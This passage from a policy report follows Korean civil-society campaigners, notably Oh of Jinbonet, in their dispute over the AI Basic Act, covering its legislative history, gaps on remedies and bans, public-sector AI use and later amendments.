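The textbooks were also expensive. The National Assembly Research Service estimated that subscriptions would cost local education offices 406.7 billion won in 2025 and 1.73 trillion won in 2028. A petition to suspend the plan drew 53,884 signatures, and 127 organisations formed a joint committee against it.

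On 26 December 2024 the National Assembly voted to reclassify the textbooks as optional teaching materials. The government vetoed the bill in January 2025 but let schools decide whether to use the textbooks when term began in March. After a change of government, the Assembly passed the reclassification again in August 2025, and the textbooks lost their official status. Teachers and parents were central to the opposition, so the outcome is weak evidence of Jinbonet's influence.

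Chang and colleagues found that agencies use AI in welfare both to care for people and to check up on them. In July 2024 the welfare ministry began making automated calls to households that might be in crisis, and extended the calls nationwide that November. Local officials use the answers to prepare visits. Public bodies also use Clova Care Call, a service from the internet company Naver that phones older people to ask about their health and meals.

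The consent form for Clova Care Call treats Naver as a separate recipient of health data, apparently so that Naver can train its AI on the calls. People who refuse cannot use the service. Chang and colleagues argue that Naver should be a contractor that uses the data only as the local authority instructs, and that the combined consent may break data-protection law. In the airport case, the regulator had classed the companies as contractors, so the ministry did not have to ask for consent. Clova Care Call does have to ask because Naver is a recipient, but the people it asks may badly want the calls. Both arrangements let companies train AI on data that people had given for a public service.

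The welfare harms that the authors describe happened abroad. In Serbia, for instance, a woman lost her benefits after the authorities counted donations for her daughter's funeral as income. A Korean welfare-voucher system suspends payments when it detects patterns such as late-night transactions. A similar mistake is possible in Korea, but the authors do not document one.

### The proposed remedies and the 2026 law

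Chang and colleagues want a register in which public institutions record each AI system's purpose, technology, functions and developer. Citizens could see which systems affect them, and the register could save money, since many local governments buy AI without a common plan. However, it might not have exposed the immigration project in time, because agencies would register a system when they adopted it, and the airport system was still in development when companies trained AI on the photographs. To catch a similar case, the register would have to cover development projects and include the sources of their training data.

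The paper also says agencies should assess a system's effects on human rights before adopting it, and should involve the people affected or groups that represent them. The Human Rights Commission published a tool for this in May 2024, but its use is voluntary, and the AI Basic Act only requires operators of high-impact AI to try to carry out such an assessment. For welfare decisions, the paper calls for rights to an explanation and an appeal, even when an official has reviewed the result, because officials may defer to the software.

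Some of this has since become law. In January 2026 the National Assembly expanded an existing act on data-based administration to cover AI, effective 28 August. According to the ZDNet Korea report *공공기관도 AI로 정책 결정…책임은 누가 지나* (이, 2026), the act introduces an impact assessment for public-sector AI that includes basic rights. It also leaves final authority and responsibility with the agency when it uses AI in a decision.

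The National Assembly Research Service found considerable gaps in the act. The act exempts many systems from the assessment, which takes place mostly before adoption and so can miss errors and bias that appear in use. It is also unclear who is responsible for each stage between collecting the data and running the system. The service urged lawmakers to add procedures for human review and for objections when a decision seriously affects someone's rights. Without such procedures, an agency's final responsibility does little to help a citizen who wants a decision changed. Chang and colleagues had asked for similar procedures eighteen months earlier.

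The registration rules that 이 describes cover the data that agencies share, not the AI systems they run, so they are not the register in the study. The new assessment is not evidence that the study influenced lawmakers, because the Human Rights Commission had recommended such an assessment in 2022.

### A guide for activists' own use of AI

Civic groups were asking public agencies for rules on AI, but most had none of their own. In January 2026 the Digital Justice Network released a *Generative AI Guide for Civil Society*. In *S.Korea*, an English extract from the guide, Oh (2026) wrote that activists were already using AI tools for work, usually on their own judgement, and that almost no organisation had a policy. To prepare the guide, the network surveyed which tools people used for which tasks, how useful they found them and what problems they had. It also held workshops with activists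 from civic groups and trade unions.

Oh warned that a chatbot's factual errors can badly damage an organisation's credibility if they get into its official documents, and that uploading personal or confidential information to an unreliable commercial service creates a security risk. The second warning matters especially to groups that use Jinbonet's servers, because an activist who pastes a membership list into a commercial chatbot gives up the protection those servers offer.

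Other advice is specific to campaigning. AI output may contain biases that conflict with a group's values, and using AI to draft statements may deprive activists of internal discussion and the practice that develops their skills. Members often discover disagreements while writing a text together, and they may publish a chatbot's plausible draft without discovering them. Oh therefore wanted organisations to set a policy together, because they may be unable to control problems that arise when each activist chooses tools privately.

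## Oh's part in the dispute over the AI Basic Act

In the guide, Oh asked civic groups to set their own rules for AI, but he wanted a law for companies and government agencies. He and his colleagues had been arguing about the contents of the AI Basic Act for three years by the time it came into force. Coalitions made the formal submissions to the National Assembly, so it is hard to know which parts Oh drafted. His own views appear in comments to the press and in an article he signed as president of Jinbonet in early 2025. He also co-wrote the 2025 study on public-sector AI, whose fifth chapter gives the campaigners' account of the law.

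### The first bill lapses

On 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the Assembly's science committee suddenly approved an AI bill. According to Chang and colleagues, the minutes show no substantial debate on the main issues. Under the bill's principle of "permit first, regulate later", companies could release AI products by default, and the state would restrict them only afterwards. The bill had no provisions for controlling risks or making companies responsible for them.

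Civic groups sent the science committee an opinion paper and asked it not to take up the bill. The science ministry, which the authors believe was effectively directing the bill's content, replied on 26 April. On 21 August the Human Rights Commission recommended that the Assembly drop the principle and add safeguards against discrimination and rights violations, including human rights impact assessments.

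The ministry removed the principle, which was the clause the groups disliked most, but added none of the duties they wanted for companies. It claimed to have changed the bill to reflect civil society's opinions, but in closed meetings with companies it said it had "minimally incorporated" them. The ministry cited the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 as a reason to pass the bill quickly, but the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May.

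### Nineteen bills and a petition

In the new Assembly, every member of the then-ruling People Power Party signed a bill by Jung Jeom-sik. It left out "permit first, regulate later" but otherwise differed little from the old text. The groups wanted a special committee to review AI legislation because AI affects matters that many standing committees handle. But the science committee kept control of the legislation and held a public hearing on 24 September 2024.

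At the hearing, Bae Kyung-hoon, head of LG's AI research institute, argued for a minimal set of standards that lawmakers could refine later. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the law to contain only basic principles, with separate rules for each field. Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic group allied with Jinbonet, called for effective enforcement. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* does not mention Oh. In July 2025, Bae became science minister, heading the ministry that administers the law.

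On 31 October, Jinbonet, PSPD, the Institute for Digital Rights and the digital committee of the lawyers' group Minbyun sent lawmakers a joint opinion on eleven pending bills, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024). They began with definitions, asking whether a hospital that uses diagnostic software on a patient is a business with duties or merely a "user", and what the patient is if the hospital is the user. Only one bill clearly separated those who develop AI from those who use it in their work.

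The science committee merged nineteen bills into one after two subcommittee meetings. The groups drafted their own bill, but it never became a formal bill in the Assembly. On 3 December they submitted it as a petition through Kim Nam-geun, a Democratic Party lawmaker, hoping to base later amendments on it. President Yoon declared martial law the same day. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December without a partisan fight.

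In his article for APC, Oh called the law an example of a global "race to the bottom", in which countries relax their rules to compete in AI. He also wrote that no lawmakers had fought to protect citizens from AI's risks. This is too harsh, since his own coalition had praised a bill by Hwang Hee that gave people the right to an explanation and to object, and a bill by Kwon Chil-seung had provided for bans. Oh was right that neither party made these protections a condition of its support. The Heinrich Böll Foundation observed in 2026 that people are often unaware of the risks of AI in hiring, welfare and finance, which may help explain why the law drew less public opposition than AI textbooks.

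Chang and colleagues nevertheless credit the final text with several improvements on the ruling party's bill. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, treats the assessment of school pupils as high-impact and strengthens the rules on labelling deepfakes. It defines affected persons and lets them report violations. It sets out the principle that they should receive a clear and meaningful explanation of important AI decisions, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The ministry gained the power to investigate companies and order corrections.

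### What the law leaves out

The science ministry argued that Korea was still at an early stage of adopting AI and should keep regulation to a minimum. In October the four groups responded with examples of harm. A bank had dismissed 240 call-centre workers after introducing an AI service, and an industrial robot had crushed a worker to death after mistaking him for a box. The robot case supports their demand for safety duties and records that investigators can use after an accident. The dismissals are a weaker example, because software can meet every safety rule and still replace workers.

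The groups' first objection to the Act is that it does not ban any use of AI. The government replied that only the European Union had such bans and that bans could hold back the industry. The groups argued that companies would resist a ban more strongly once they had built a product, and that letting them develop something the state might later prohibit was bad industrial policy. This argument is persuasive for uses that Korea is likely to ban eventually, but it doesn't help decide which uses those are.

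Oh repeated the objection in November 2025 as director of the Digital Justice Network, in Hankyung's *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation*. He said the EU "outright bans" systems such as facial recognition in public spaces, while the Korean law "includes no prohibitions whatsoever". He was right about the Korean law but overstated the EU ban, which has exceptions, including for some police use of live facial recognition.

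The groups also consider the high-impact category too narrow. The law lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water and health care. It also lets the government add others by decree, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The government's draft decree of November 2025 added none. Chang and colleagues were unsure whether the list covered emotion recognition, systems used to influence elections or AI that helps judges reach decisions. Hankyung pointed to Hyundai Steel's use of robot dogs at its Dangjin plant, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers. The robots would probably fall outside the category, because the guidelines generally exclude surveillance technology that poses no direct danger to life or physical safety.

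Companies objected to the same category because it might cover too much. Jeon Su-bong of the Center for Free Enterprise, a free-market think tank, wrote in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (2025) that firms welcomed the legal certainty and state support but feared a vague definition. In March 2025, 65 experts jointly sought amendments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. A more exact list would help companies tell whether the category covers them and let the groups see which uses were missing, although the two sides would still disagree about how long the list should be.

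The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, objected more broadly to the Act's regulatory provisions in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025). It praised the Act's measures for building up the industry but argued that lawmakers had misjudged the risks of AI. In its view, labels, computing thresholds and reporting duties for high-impact AI add administrative work without making companies more accountable. The four groups had also called the proposed duties ineffective, but they wanted the duties made more specific and violations punished.

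Under the Act, a company that breaches its duties on high-impact AI is fined only if it then ignores a corrective order. The ministry had argued that penalties required social consensus, and the groups asked why the rest of the law had not needed it. A better reason for caution is that punishing companies for breaching vague duties would be unfair. The groups accepted that penalties would require more precise rules. The ministry planned to wait at least a year before imposing any fines, so companies are unlikely to face them before late January 2027.

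The groups wanted developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish an overview of their training data and how they handled copyright and personal information. Without it, a writer or a patient may never learn that a company used their work or records. Copyright was also in dispute when the Assembly's judiciary committee approved the bill on 17 December 2024. The ministry responded to the disagreements by saying that lawmakers could pass follow-up legislation, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*.

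The groups wanted the law to require human rights impact assessments, not just attempts at them, at least from businesses that use high-risk AI. ITIF's warning about paperwork has some merit here, because an assessment that nobody checks may change nothing. That is also a reason to give an outside body such as the Human Rights Commission a role, as Chang proposed in *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* (2026), an interview in a Korean health-equity journal.

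### A rejected job applicant

In his APC article, Oh asked how job seekers could recognise and challenge bias in recruitment software. Suppose a company rejects an applicant because software it bought scored their recorded interview too low. The Act treats AI used in hiring as high-impact, but its duties fall mainly on the software supplier. The supplier must take safety measures and tell the user, who is the employer and not the applicant, that the product relies on high-impact AI.

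An employer that uses AI in hiring has no duty to explain anything to the applicant. Hankyung reported that the ministry's draft decree and notices classed such companies as "users", along with hospitals that use AI for diagnosis and banks that use it to assess loans. The four groups had raised this problem a year earlier with their hospital example. In her January 2026 interview, Chang called the exemption of such users the law's biggest problem.

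The applicant is an affected person under the Act and can complain to the ministry, which can investigate the supplier and order it to correct a violation. But an applicant who isn't told that software scored the interview has no obvious reason to complain. The Act's principle on explanations doesn't solve this, because the Act provides no procedure for claiming an explanation.

Chang and colleagues note that data-protection law lets people refuse a fully automated decision, or demand an explanation of it, if it significantly affects their rights or obligations. This could help the applicant if the software alone made the decision. But if a recruiter looked at the scores and approved the rejections, the employer could argue that the decision was not fully automated, even if the recruiter never questioned a score.

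The coalition designed its own bill to provide remedies. If the bill followed the opinion of 31 October, the employer would count as an operator and would have to use the software as the developer instructed, monitor it, assess its effects on human rights and tell applicants about its use. The developer would have to keep technical records and check that its training data was suitable. The applicant could ask for an explanation, contest the result and complain to an authority independent of the science ministry.

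These rights would let the applicant find out whether the software had rejected them for a lawful reason, though they would not guarantee another interview. The records would let an investigator check whether the software treated some groups worse than others. The drawback is that every employer using such software, including small ones, would have to monitor and assess it.

Choi's proposal for separate rules in each field could achieve much the same for the applicant through employment law, provided that lawmakers actually wrote those rules. Nearly two years after the Act passed, the problem was still familiar enough for a Green Party official to use it in a headline. *"내가 떨어진 이유가 AI 때문?" AI열풍 속에 비어 있는 논의들* (문, 2026) begins with a person asking whether AI was the reason for their rejection.

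### Military AI and the most capable models

The Act does not apply to AI used for defence or national security. Chang and colleagues write that lawmakers added this exemption at the request of the National Intelligence Service (NIS). The government and the Assembly said separate legislation should cover such systems. Chang and colleagues replied that nobody knew when that legislation would come, and that the Act could have applied to these systems while leaving room for special laws.

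The EU's AI Act, which the groups often cite as a model, also exempts military and national-security systems, so Korea's exemption is not unusual. The stronger argument against it concerns Korea's own institutions. Critics of the exemption distrust the NIS for much the same reasons that Oh gave for keeping it out of cybersecurity policy, and the military had taken part in the martial law of December 2024 only three weeks before the Assembly passed the exemption. The exemption is also likely to matter more over time, since the government's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), its national AI action plan, makes AI-based defence one of twelve strategic fields.

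In October 2024 the four groups had asked lawmakers to consider treating AI for espionage, counter-intelligence and the operation of weapons as high-risk. This would have required safeguards for these uses rather than banning them. Neither their opinion nor Oh's article addresses how much control a human should keep over a weapon that selects its own targets.

To make powerful general-purpose models safer, the groups supported a national AI safety institute, safety duties for models above a certain level of risk, and an emergency stop for high-risk systems. The Act meets part of this by providing for an institute and requiring developers to identify and reduce risks in systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. ITIF, a think tank, opposes such thresholds, so it and the groups disagree about whether the law should have the rule at all.

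Minbyun's digital committee also released a joint civil-society comment before the Seoul summit in May 2024, welcoming the discussion of AI safety and calling for strong international rules. Oh took a similar position in his article, promising to contribute to global norms by sharing Korea's experience with other countries. But his examples are recruitment software, police cameras and AI textbooks. Neither his article nor chapter 5 discusses how to control an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions, or whether governments should limit the training of the most capable models.

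### Amendments and pending bills

The Assembly passed its first major amendment on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*, described changes to the presidential AI committee, preparations for artificial general intelligence and more support for innovation. None of the amended law's article titles, as listed in English by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, concerns prohibited uses or remedies for affected persons. The three articles numbered as later insertions all promote the industry, by helping with the cost of AI services and supporting research institutes.

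The amendment also requires the government to involve "AI-vulnerable groups" in making policy. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's briefing *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the ministry's draft decree of May 2026 included job seekers in these groups. It did so because they may be unable to afford powerful AI services, not because employers may use AI to reject them. Job applicants therefore gained a claim to be heard on policy but still had no right to an explanation from the employer.

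Lawmakers proposed nine more amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes several that overlap with the groups' concerns. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party wants the high-impact category to include AI that strongly influences how employers assign work and manage staff. This would meet part of the groups' demand for a wider scope, since in 2024 they had asked for decisions on job placement and task allocation to count as high-risk.

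Other bills address different problems or favour developers. A bill from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. It focuses on cyberattacks on infrastructure, but it is closer to the concern about powerful models than most of Oh's examples are. A bill from Lee Hoon-gi of the Democratic Party would state in law that developers may use non-personal data for training but, as 안 describes it, does not include the disclosure that the groups wanted. None of the bills in 안's account would ban particular uses of AI or remove the defence exemption.

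On 3 September 2026, Cha Ji-ho and eleven other lawmakers proposed an "AI Basic Society" bill, which is the closest match to the demand for remedies. ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) reports that the bill would give people rights to an explanation and reconsideration of AI decisions, along with fair access to AI public services. Its sponsors want to supplement the AI Basic Act, which they think concentrates on industry, technology and safety. Oh's criticism is similar. Because the bill focuses on public services, it would probably do most for someone refused a public benefit and may not help an applicant rejected by a private company.

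On 6 November 2026 the government's National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework to make ministries' AI legislation more consistent (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, told the meeting that the AI Basic Act would be at the centre, so that companies could plan ahead and citizens could feel secure, according to the Electronic Times. In July, companies had still been asking for clearer criteria for high-impact AI, as Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported. The framework could give them more consistent rules, but it also makes the Act's gaps more important. If ministries treat the Act as the limit of what they may require, employment law is less likely to impose on employers the duties that Oh's coalition wanted.
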